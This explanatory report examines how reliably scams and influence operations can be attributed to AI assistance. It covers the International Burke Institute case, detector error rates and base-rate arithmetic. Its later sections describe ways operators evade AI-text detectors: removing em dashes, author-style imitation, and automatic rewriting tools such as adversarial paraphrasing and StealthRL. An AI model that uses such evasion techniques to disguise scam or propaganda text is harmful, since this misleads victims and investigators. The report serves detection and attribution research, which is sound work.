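# How reliably scams and influence operations can be attributed to AI assistance

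## What it means to say that AI assisted an operation

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Its operators typically set up fake accounts, news sites or institutes and buy advertising to promote them. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removes such networks because their members mislead people about who they are, regardless of what they post. Online fraud uses many of the same tools to get money. In a romance scam, for instance, the operator poses as a fictitious partner and persuades the victim to send money.

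Scammers and influence operators both now use generative AI, and official statements about it have become sweeping. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, calls AI "fully embedded" in Russian and Chinese operations. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) found some generative AI in every influence network it described. Such statements can be true but not very informative. Meta's count includes everything from a generated profile photo to an automated production line for text, pictures and video. The report's summaries of two of the networks, one run from France and Spain and one from Russia, do not mention AI, so a reader cannot tell what those networks used it for.

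### Three separate questions

Reports on misuse often merge three findings. The first is that someone used generative AI in a given message, file or operation (AI-use attribution). The second is that a particular model produced the material (model attribution). The third is that a particular person, group or state was behind the operation (actor attribution).

Investigators can establish any one of these without the others. A test on a suspicious post may give good grounds for thinking that a model wrote it, without indicating which model. A provider, a company that runs a model for customers and can see how they use it, may find the same post in its records. That identifies the model, but the provider may know the customer only as someone who writes in Russian and hides their location. Police can arrest a fraud gang without learning whether a chatbot wrote its scripts.

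A headline can obscure how an operation used AI. In August 2026, Meta reported that it had removed 35 Facebook and Instagram accounts that it linked to actors in Iran, whose operators posed as American students and activists. Meta found that the operators had generated some of the content with AI, but it did not name a model. Axios called this an "AI operation" in the headline of *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

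### Degrees of assistance, and whether it mattered

AI assistance is any use of a generative model in an operation. In the lightest uses, a person writes the text and a model translates it or corrects the grammar. In heavier uses, the model drafts the text from a short instruction, or makes pictures, voices and videos for a fake person. A model can also write or help design the software that an operation runs on. In the heaviest uses, the model converses with strangers without a human operator.

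Operators mix these kinds of assistance. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts, likely from China, whose users had ChatGPT write short comments, draw political cartoons, edit work reports and help design systems for monitoring social media. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. The scammers prompted ChatGPT by hand for some of the work and also ran an automated chatbot. Meta took down a commercial network in Israel that had connected its fake accounts to an AI service, which mass-produced comments to fit each post.

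An operation used AI if a model had any part in it, but AI contributed only if the operation would have turned out differently without the model. It might have been smaller, slower, more expensive or easier to spot, or it might never have launched. Because a log of prompts doesn't show what would have happened without the model, establishing contribution requires a comparison, either with the same operators before they adopted the model or with similar operators who didn't use one.

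How much an operation used AI is a poor guide to how much AI contributed to its success. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) concluded from fieldwork in Taiwan and India that AI helped propagandists mainly by making it easier to work across languages and formats and to evade detection. If so, routine translation may make more difference than a striking fake video. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) raised the possibility that the quality of fake content matters less to a campaign's success than the difficulty of getting it in front of people. In that case, a model that only improves the prose would contribute little. This hypothesis rested on thin evidence and predates the automated posting that Meta now describes.

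### Four hard cases

Suppose an operator writes an article in Russian and runs it through a translation service. Whether this counts as AI assistance depends on the technology the service uses. Google brought its generative model Gemini to text translation in December 2025 (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*). Translating the same article with Google Translate could therefore count as AI assistance or not, depending on whether the operator did it before or after that change.

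Researchers have not agreed on what counts as machine-written text either. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) collects definitions from earlier papers (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT). The broadest covers any text that a machine produced, modified or extended, including translations. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool for journalists that aims to detect only text with a malicious purpose, and excludes machine translation and grammar correction as legitimate uses. That distinction works badly here, because a propagandist can use machine translation maliciously even though the machine did not compose the text. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) leaves open whether translation counts, since a translation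 has to match an existing text.

Detectors, which judge from the content alone whether AI made it, do not follow any of these distinctions. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) describes an Italian editor who had translated 57 articles from French, which one detector flagged and another passed. The accurate description of such a text is "human-written, machine-translated", since "AI-generated" alone is misleading.

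In the second case, a model writes a draft and a person rewrites it by hand. The operation used AI, but the published wording may be mostly human. Geng and Poibeau point out that human and machine text differ in how they were produced, while an examiner sees only the result. They cite evidence that detection gets worse as the human revises more. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite arrangement, in which a person supplies the content and a model writes the prose. Models expanded the key points of human-written reviews of scientific papers from about 163 words on average to about 679. The commercial detector Pangram labelled 92.6% of the results "AI" and only 5.8% "Mixed", although the main judgements had come from a person. Similarly, when an operator supplies the political line and a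 chatbot writes the prose, an "AI" label correctly describes the wording but doesn't show who decided what to say.

If an operation uses a cloned voice to read a script that a person wrote, an examiner should find AI in the recording but not in the transcript, and both findings would be correct. How much the AI contributes depends on the scheme. If the victim pays because the caller sounds like her son, the fraud depends on the cloned voice. If the voice only narrates a propaganda clip, a hired speaker could have done the same job.

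Finally, people may write all the posts themselves but publish them with software that a model wrote. No test of the messages could reveal this assistance, because a model composed none of the text. In a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, Meta's investigators noticed one set of accounts posting identical text in very quick succession, which suggests a script. The timing doesn't show whether a programmer or a model wrote the script, but the code itself or an AI provider's records might.

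### The International Burke Institute

On 25 August 2026 OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, announced that it had banned a group of accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The institute's website featured a list of eminent scholars, a library of articles and a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is unusually clear about what the company's model did and did not make. Meta then used information from OpenAI to examine the same operation on its own platforms. Their combined findings are as follows.

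| Part of the operation | What investigators found | Which model |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional posts, replies to real users, German-language Telegram posts | Written with ChatGPT | OpenAI's |
| Logos for a dozen Telegram channels | Made with ChatGPT | OpenAI's |
| Articles credited to experts | 34 of a sample of 36 copied from elsewhere on the internet | None needed for copying |
| Some other website articles | Apparently drafted by a Slavic speaker, then machine-translated | Unknown |
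| Country reports based on the index | Not from OpenAI's models | Unknown, if any |
| Photos and videos of invented analysts on Instagram | AI-generated, according to Meta | Not named |
| Papers placed on academic hosting sites | Fabricated, with fictitious authors, according to Meta | Not named |

"An AI-enabled operation" accurately describes the first two rows and the Instagram personas, but not the 34 copied articles, which real scholars wrote. Nobody outside the operation knows whether it describes the country reports. OpenAI can rule out its own models, but the operators could have written the reports themselves, used another provider's model, or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider seeing its use. The machine-translated articles raise the same problem as the first hard case. OpenAI's evidence of machine translation is a reference to Germany's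 "Svetofor coalition", where *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages. An English or German writer is unlikely to have used that word, which suggests that the text was translated from a Slavic draft but doesn't show whether a generative model translated it.

Retellings lost these distinctions within days. The text of Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes AI as a tool for promoting the institute, which fits the findings. But the summary line above it says the operators used ChatGPT to build the institute, "complete with papers", which OpenAI never claimed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that all 34 articles carried the wrong author's name, but OpenAI had said that the operators copied all 34 and misattributed some. He also found independent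 evidence. A professor listed as one of the institute's experts told him she had no connection with it, and after OpenAI's announcement someone changed the author's name on one of the articles OpenAI had singled out.

It is less clear who ran the operation than which model wrote the posts. The account holders prompted in Russian, connected through VPNs (services that mask a user's location) and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic signs that they were Russian. OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, and Meta found links to actors there, but neither company named an organisation. In *International Burke Institute*, Šlerka (2026) cites leaked documents in which the Social Design Agency, a Moscow propaganda firm, was planning influence operations as early as 2024. This is a lead, but one firm's plan does not by itself identify the people behind these accounts. OpenAI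 also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators. The institute denied that it was a front for foreign operations in a statement reported by The Jerusalem Post.

The operators could have copied the library, borrowed the names and built the website without a chatbot. ChatGPT probably made their promotion cheaper and its English less likely to expose them, though typical posts drew few views. The Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but nobody has shown how much of that following came from generated text or logos. Using ChatGPT also hurt the operators, because OpenAI's inquiry began with the generated posts and led to the whole institute.

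AI may have contributed more to a different think tank. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, an Israel-funded site that published more than 100 articles in under a month. According to 404 Media, the essays themselves are AI-written. Without the model, the site would need a staff of writers to keep up that pace.

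### Kinds of evidence and their errors

Investigators can establish AI use in several ways, each better suited to some of the three questions than others. Text detectors and forensic tests on images, sound and video help them judge whether AI made an item. Comparing writing styles can sometimes suggest an author or a model. A watermark, a hidden statistical signal that a model puts into content as it generates it, can point to the model. A provenance record, which is signed information attached to a file about how it was made and edited, can do the same. Providers' records can tie an item to a model and an account, as they did for the Burke posts, and operators sometimes reveal themselves by mistake. Aggregate statistics can be used to estimate how common AI is across many items, but not to determine whether AI made a particular one. Meta found its networks mostly through the behaviour of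 accounts, which is good evidence of coordination and deception but does not by itself show whether AI was used.

How far to trust a test depends on three numbers. The true positive rate is the share of AI-made items that the test flags. The AI-made items it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it flags as AI-made. The base rate is the share of AI-made items among everything tested. When the base rate is low, even a small false positive rate can produce more wrong accusations than right ones.

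All three depend on what counts as "AI-made". Saha and colleagues ran Pangram on peer reviews with known histories. It caught 98.3% of the reviews that models had written outright and flagged none of the purely human ones. Of the human reviews that a model had only polished, it labelled 3.1% "AI" and 74.7% "Human", and put the rest in between. The 3.1% are false positives if the rules allow polishing, and the 74.7% are false negatives if the rules forbid all AI use. Results also vary with the model that did the polishing. Saha and Feizi (2025) found in *Almost AI, Almost Human* that detectors on average flagged 46% of the texts polished by one older model and 23% of those polished by a newer one.

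The base rate of AI assistance also depends on how it is defined. Pangram's makers estimated that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues think this figure probably includes many reviews that people wrote with some help from AI.

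## Detecting machine-written text that nobody has disguised

Detectors work best on text that someone has copied from a chatbot and posted unchanged. Their accuracy on such text is the most investigators can expect once an operator tries to hide the AI. An early detector, which OpenAI released in January 2023, caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, by the company's own figures. OpenAI withdrew it that July for poor accuracy. The best detectors of 2026 catch about 97% or more of longer English texts written entirely by a model, and they almost never flag human writing. There is much less evidence of how well they work on the short, multilingual and partly edited messages that scammers and propagandists send.

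### How detectors work

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. A language model works through a text from left to right and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, models use tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A chatbot writes by drawing from these probabilities, so most of its words are ones that it, and similar models, rate as likely. People pick unlikely words more often. The detector therefore runs a suspicious text through a language model, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and averages over all *n* words:

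average surprise = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

Raising *e* to this average gives the text's perplexity. For example, if the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. The detector flags texts whose perplexity is below a chosen threshold.

Perplexity alone can't separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the subject. A standard legal clause is predictable even when a person wrote it, and a chatbot given an unusual request can produce unusual text. Binoculars, an open-source detector from 2024, corrects for this with a second model. It divides the text's average surprise by the average surprise expected if the second model had chosen each next word. A low ratio means the text is about as predictable as a model's own continuation of the same passage would be.

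The other kind of detector is a classifier. Its developers feed a neural network many texts labelled "human" or "AI" and adjust it until its scores separate the two. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Emi and Spero did this at Pangram Labs, which they founded. They paired human texts with AI texts of similar length on the same subject, so that the network could not succeed by learning which subjects chatbots write about. Then they searched for human texts that the network wrongly flagged as AI, generated AI counterparts to them, and retrained the network on these pairs.

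A classifier gives a text a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which the text counts as AI-made. Raising this threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. Pangram 4, released in July 2026, is also designed to locate the AI-made parts of a document. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) describes the method using the company's model card. The software cuts a long text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, labels each token as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and groups the labelled tokens into passages of at least about two sentences. A paragraph can therefore get one label on its own and another inside a longer document. The software also reports "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, but Pangram warns that this is not a calibrated probability, so "high" does not mean, for example, a 95% chance that AI wrote the text.

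Developers have to update classifiers as new models appear. Pangram's *Model card* (2026) for version 3.3 lists better detection of the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI among the reasons for the release. According to Kharisma, the next version missed 0.5% of texts from Google's Gemini models, down from 5.1%. A published error rate therefore describes one version of a detector on one set of models, and an investigator who cites it should name both.

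A newer alternative is to ask a general-purpose chatbot. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave 72 models one document at a time, with no web access, and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models at the end of 2026, was right 94% of the time. Such models also quote the phrases behind their answer, which an investigator can then check. They can be cheaper too. At standard prices, checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1.

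### The University of Chicago test

The most detailed outside comparison of commercial detectors is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by Jabarian and Imas (2025) of the University of Chicago. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They had four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length. They then ran all the text through three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and the open-source classifier RoBERTa. They declared no conflict of interest and received funding from the university and a Google Cloud research programme.

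The table gives the range of error rates across genres and generating models. Each cell shows the false positive rate, followed by the share of AI-made passages that the detector missed.

| Length of passage | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (novels, résumés; roughly 800–1,000 words) | 0% / 0% | 0.1–0.3% / 0–0.6% | 0–0.5% / 0–3.2% |
| Medium (news, blogs; roughly 200–460 words) | 0–0.1% / 0–1% | 0–0.3% / 0–2.1% | 0.5–1% / 0–4.5% |
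| Short (reviews; roughly 80–130 words) | 0.5–0.8% / 0–2% | 1.7–2.2% / 0–4.5% | 1–2.4% / 0.5–7% |
| Under 50 words | 0–2.5% / 0–22% | Rejected some texts | 0–3.3% / 0–44% |

The RoBERTa detector, trained on the output of GPT-2 (2019), was too inaccurate to be useful. It flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages as AI-written, depending on the genre, and missed up to 51% of the AI-written ones.

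The figures for passages over 50 words somewhat overstate every detector's accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas picked the best threshold for each detector and genre after seeing which texts were AI-made. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. An investigator with an unlabelled post can't tune a detector this way. With a single threshold of 0.5 for everything, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI-made ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed 0.25% to 2.9% of the AI-made ones. OriginalityAI flagged only 0.1% of the human passages but missed up to 37% of the AI-made ones. It almost always scored AI-made novels higher than human ones, but many of the AI-made novels still scored below 0.5.

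The results for very short texts are based on about 160 human passages. Pangram's worst result was missing 22% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4, which is probably two out of nine, since every rate in that genre is a multiple of one ninth. The false positives are more worrying for anyone who screens messages, because Pangram flagged 1.9% of human Amazon reviews under 50 words, compared with 0.5% of those of all lengths.

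Jabarian and Imas also propose a way to compare detectors whose scores mean different things. An organisation decides what share of human texts it can tolerate flagging, say 0.5%, then sets each detector's threshold to stay within this cap and compares how many AI-made texts each one misses. Only Pangram met a 0.5% cap without missing many more AI-made texts. Under the strictest cap, 0.01%, it still missed only about 1% of the texts from most models, while GPTZero and OriginalityAI did poorly until the cap was relaxed to 1%. However, the sample is too small to show that a detector's true rate of wrong flags is as low as 0.01%. One wrong flag among the 1,992 human passages is already 0.05%, so a detector can meet the strictest cap only by making no wrong flags.

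In a final test, every AI-made passage went through a commercial tool that rewrites text to look human. Pangram still caught nearly all the long passages and missed slightly more of the short ones. OriginalityAI missed about 5% of the longer texts and up to 21% of the shorter ones. GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. A detector that does well on unaltered text can therefore fail badly after one automatic rewrite. The test covered only one rewriting tool in 2025, and other kinds of disguise work differently. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Pangram missed about 10% of texts in which a model imitated a particular author's style.

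### Pangram 4 and who tested it

Pangram reports error rates for its new version that are far lower than any the Chicago study could have confirmed. According to the company's own benchmarks, reported in The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026), Pangram 4 catches 99.66% of AI-made text and wrongly flags 0.0041% of human text, or about one document in 24,000. Kharisma reports that Pangram measured the false positive rate on a million English web texts, which means about 41 wrong flags, and the detection rate on roughly 520,000 texts from 26 models.

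Other researchers have since run the new version on their own collections. Desai and colleagues tested it on 24 public datasets of essays, news, fiction, reviews and other writing, though Pangram's co-founder, Emi, is one of those colleagues. The most useful check without such a tie is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers needed reliable error rates to estimate how much of the web is AI-made, so they ran detectors on control pages from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text.

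| Who ran the test | Version | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | AI-made texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 4 | 1,000,000 | 0.0041% | 99.66% |
| Desai and colleagues, including Pangram's co-founder | 4.1 | 9,687 | None | About 97% |
| Visokay and colleagues, at US universities | 4 | 20,100 | 2 (0.01%) | 71% outside English |
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold of 0.5 | 2025 version | 1,992 | None | 97–99% |

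If a test finds no errors in *n* texts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). That limit is 0.03% for the 9,687 documents and 0.15% for the 1,992 passages. Two errors in 20,100 pages are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.04%. The outside tests therefore support a false positive rate of around 0.01% on ordinary web pages and long English documents, but they can't confirm Pangram's more precise figure. The study by Desai and colleagues found a miss rate of 3%, which is still very good but higher than the 0.34% in the company's own test.

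The false positive rate also depends on which human texts are counted. Desai and colleagues excluded all non-English documents and some messy web text because they suspected that machine translation had been involved. This is a reasonable way to get a clean sample of human writing, but it also removes the kind of text that a foreign influence operation is likely to publish.

Detectors agree less on real articles of unknown origin than on benchmarks. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) took 500 newspaper articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human, and ran them through GPTZero. The two detectors disagreed on 118 of the 1,000 articles, and in 108 of those Pangram's label was "AI" and GPTZero's was "human". At least one detector must have been wrong each time, but nobody knows which. By contrast,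 neither detector made an error when *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested both on 200 human texts from a standard benchmark and on newly generated AI texts.

Some specialists still distrust commercial detectors, including a University of Florida team (2026) that concluded they are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". The team's objection is partly about robustness, a weakness the Chicago test of rewriting also found in some products. But the measurements above make it hard to justify dismissing detectors altogether for undisguised English text of a few hundred words.

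### Why scam and propaganda text is harder

**Short messages.** A detector adds up many weak clues, and a short text contains few of them. Masrour, in *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?*, gives the example of "delve", a word that chatbots overuse. People use it too, so a reader who sees it in a text of only a few words can't tell who wrote the text. Pangram therefore refuses texts under 50 words. Its model card, as Kharisma quotes it, also warns of errors on "short conversational replies" and on "templated or automated writing". Much of what a romance scammer sends fits these descriptions, as do many of the comments that influence operations leave on other people's posts.

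An investigator can reach the minimum length by joining many messages from one account. This helps if the same writer, human or machine, produced all of them. If a person wrote some and a chatbot wrote the rest, the combined text has no single correct label, and the error rates above don't apply to it.

**Other languages.** By the company's own figures, as reported by Kharisma, Pangram 4 misses 0.34% of AI-made texts in English, 1.24% across 18 languages, 3.2% in Persian and 5.3% in Urdu. Its highest false-positive rate in any language is 0.04%, for Ukrainian. On a multilingual benchmark, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 missed 29% of the non-English AI-made texts, Pangram's free open version missed 64%, and Binoculars missed 85%. The company and Visokay's team tested different texts, which may explain part of the gap between their results for Pangram 4. Until someone explains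 the gap, an investigator should not treat a "human" verdict on a non-English post as strong evidence that a person wrote it.

When Pangram released version 3.3 in May 2026, it reported slightly more false positives on human text that had gone through Google Translate. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the model card for version 4.1 puts AI translations out of scope. Pangram therefore offers no accuracy figure for text that an operator writes in Russian and publishes in machine-translated German.

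**Non-native writers.** Second-language writers tend to use common words and simple constructions, which makes their text more predictable. A detector that relies on perplexity can mistake such text for machine writing. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* cites several studies that raise this fairness concern. The problem seems smaller with current classifiers, although the evidence is limited. Pangram says that version 3.3 reduced false positives on non-native English, and Kharisma describes a Belgian study in which Pangram flagged none of 40 human papers by second-language writers. Those were academic papers of at least 4,000 words, and zero errors in 40 texts is compatible with a false positive rate of about 7%. Many scammers write in a second language, so a detector with this bias would flag their own writing as AI-made and exaggerate how much they use AI.

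Desai and colleagues counted any human text that a model had polished as AI prose, including one set in which the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. By that strict standard, the leading chatbots correctly classified 77% to 81% of such texts, and ProseLens, a trained detector, correctly classified 48%. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram because it applies an "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing.

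Pangram tested how often its own detector mistakes lightly polished writing for AI-generated text. The company had writing assistants such as Grammarly edit students' work, and Pangram 4 labelled 0.01% of the results fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues found a far higher rate for polished peer reviews, where the polishing may have been heavier or the detector older. A single error rate for "AI-polished text" is hard to interpret without a description of the polishing.

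Intermediate labels such as "mixed" or "lightly AI-assisted" produce more false positives than a plain "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university applications from before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI", but the false positive rate rose sharply when "mixed" labels also counted as AI use. For GPTZero, it rose about tenfold when low-confidence verdicts counted too. Pangram's *Introducing AI assistance detection* gives similar figures for an earlier version. It labeled 0.0064% of human essays fully AI-generated, but gave about 0.16%, or 25 times as many, some label other than "human". An agency that wants to count every use of AI, however slight, has to accept this higher rate.

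Some models can now judge separately who wrote the words and who supplied the ideas. In the sample used by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised human ideas behind AI prose in 99% of cases and AI ideas behind human prose in 98%, though Google's Gemini 4 Argon recognised the latter in only 30%. If this works on propaganda, it could help to distinguish operators who use a chatbot to translate or edit from those who have it supply the arguments. The test used essays, stories, reviews and articles, which give a model far more evidence than a two-line political comment.

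### What one flag proves

Suppose that a detector flags a message. How likely is it that AI made it? The answer depends on the true positive rate *t*, the false positive rate *f* and the base rate *b*. Among all the messages tested, a share *b* × *t* are AI-made and flagged, while a share (1 − *b*) × *f* are human and flagged. The probability that a flagged message is AI-made is the first share divided by the total:

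P(AI-made, given a flag) = *b* × *t* / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The probability that a flagged message is AI-made follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose 5% of 10,000 messages are AI-made, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 475 of the 500 AI-made messages and 95 of the 9,500 human messages, so 83% of the flagged messages are AI-made. If the false positive rate is 0.01%, the detector flags only about one human message, and the probability rises to 99.8%. With OpenAI's 2023 detector, it would have been 13% at the same base rate.

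The next table keeps the true positive rate at 95% and varies the other two numbers.

| Base rate | Probability that a flagged message is AI-made, with 1% false positives | With 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1% | 49% | 99% |
| 5% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 25% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

When AI-made messages are rare, even small uncertainties about the false positive rate matter. The control pages of Visokay and colleagues are consistent with a rate of up to about 0.04%. That rate would lower the probability that a flagged message is AI-made from 99.8% to only 99.2% at a base rate of 5%, but from 90% to 70% at a base rate of 0.1%.

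The error rates must also come from texts like the message in question. The 0.01% from web pages does not apply to a 40-word comment. On Amazon reviews of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that the 2025 version of Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human-written ones and caught about 99% of the AI-made ones. If 5% of such texts are AI-made, a flagged text has about a 74% chance of being one of them. That may justify a closer look at an account, but it would be weak grounds for a public accusation.

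Additional flags add less evidence than they seem to. Two flags together would be very strong evidence if the tests made their mistakes independently, because a human-written message would rarely fail both. But a person whose style triggers a detector once will probably trigger it again, so ten flagged posts from one account are not ten separate pieces of evidence. Related detectors can also share mistakes, which is why Visokay and colleagues declined to treat Pangram 4 as a second opinion on the open version. Evidence of a different kind, such as a provider's records, is stronger than another run of the same software.

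Correctly flagging a message as AI-written does not show that it belongs to a scam or an influence operation. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026, and most of those pages have nothing to do with either. As ordinary people and businesses use chatbots more, flags become less useful for finding scammers and influence operators, even though they are more likely to be correct.

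## Detecting machine-written text that has been disguised

Some scammers now edit out the signs that readers associate with chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a fraud network, probably based in Cambodia, that asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes (long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing) or seems to have deleted them by hand before posting. OpenAI inferred that the scammers knew about the online discussion of em dashes, which had been going on for months. A probable Chinese influence operation left the dashes in its posts about the South China Sea. OpenAI named it "Nine—emdash Line", after the dashes and the "nine-dash line" that marks China's territorial claims there.

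Deleting em dashes can fool a reader who looks for them, but it should matter much less to a detector, which uses many other clues. To fool a detector, an operator has to change the overall statistical pattern that separates a model's prose from a person's. OpenAI does not report running a detector on the scammers' messages, so nobody knows what difference this edit made. It did not hide the messages from OpenAI, which could see the request.

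Early detectors relied so heavily on a single pattern that a light revision could defeat them. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. After ChatGPT revised the same essays, the share flagged fell to 11.6%.

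### Imitating a particular author

Commercial detectors have improved a great deal since then. In 2026 Epoch AI tested three of them on passages in which a model imitated a real author. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022, with five from each of 99 well-known writers, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one passage in the author's style and one in response to a plain request for a text on the same subject, which made 297 AI passages of each kind. The detectors were the versions available in June 2026, including Pangram 3.3.2, the predecessor of Pangram 4.

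| | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| AI passages missed, plain request | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| AI passages missed, imitation | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitated fiction missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated blogs missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

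Scientific writing accounts for 25 of Pangram's 30 misses. Epoch AI doesn't explain why, but scientists follow strict conventions, so a machine imitation may differ less from a human paper. This weakness matters when checking papers from fake research institutes such as the International Burke Institute.

The choice of model also mattered. One of the three models produced 20 of the 30 passages that Pangram missed, including 16 of that model's 33 scientific imitations. With only 33 passages, the true miss rate for that model's scientific imitations could be anywhere from about a third to about two thirds.

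Pangram labelled 12 of its 30 misses "Mixed", and GPTZero did the same with 6 of its 32. Epoch AI counted these as misses because a model had written the whole passage. Treating "Mixed" as a reason for suspicion would have reduced the share of imitations missed to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. It would have added no false positives in this test, since neither detector gave the label to any human passage.

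The test covered one kind of disguise, one length of text and writers whose work the models had probably seen in training. An operator posing as an ordinary American voter has no such writer to imitate. The results are therefore a better guide to essays and articles than to social media comments.

### Text rewritten by software

Detectors have done much worse in laboratory tests of automatic rewriting. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) reduced the true positive rate by an average of 88% across eight detectors. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) lowered the average detection rate of four detectors to 2.4%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

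Both studies used mostly older detectors that anyone can download, and many of these performed poorly even on undisguised text. Two of the eight in the 2025 study only check for watermarks. The other six caught between 12% and 77% of the AI texts before any rewriting. In the 2026 study, the four detectors caught 45% on average before rewriting. The best one fell from 84% to 9%. The other three caught 0.2% afterward, which is lower than the rate at which they flagged human writing. Neither study tested Pangram or GPTZero.

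Disguising a text can also damage it. An AI judge rated Ranganath and Ramesh's rewritten texts 2.5 out of 5 for quality on average, compared with 3.8 for ordinary paraphrases, and an automatic check found that the meaning had often changed. A propagandist might put up with clumsy prose, but a scammer needs the victim to understand the payment instructions. The rewrites in the 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues scored better, with another AI judge rating 87% of them 4 or 5 out of 5.

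Detector companies have responded by training on rewritten text. In *DAMAGE* (2025), Masrour, Emi and Spero examined 19 commercial paraphrasing and rewriting tools and built a detector at Pangram Labs to withstand them. They rewrote both human and AI documents for the training data and kept the original labels, so that the network would not learn to treat rewriting as a sign of AI. They then tested it on student essays, setting each detector's threshold to wrongly flag 5% of human essays.

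| Detector | AI essays caught | AI essays caught after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| DAMAGE | 100% | 98% |
| The same detector, trained without rewritten text | 100% | 96% |
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60% |
| Binoculars | 94% | 28% |

A 5% false positive rate is too high for screening messages. At that rate, if 5% of messages were AI-made, only about half of the messages DAMAGE flagged would be AI-made. At its normal threshold, DAMAGE caught 97% of the rewritten AI essays and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the human ones. The version trained without rewritten text caught only 73% but wrongly flagged just 0.27%. In this prototype, better detection of rewritten text came with about twelve times as many false positives.

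Pangram's commercial detector seems to have mostly avoided that problem. It flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human-written passages, and it still caught nearly all the long texts that Jabarian and Imas put through a rewriting tool. Pangram Labs also tuned a rewriter to evade its DAMAGE detector, but Masrour and colleagues found that DAMAGE still caught 93% of the output at its normal threshold. That was a single attempt by the detector's own makers, and a determined opponent might do better.

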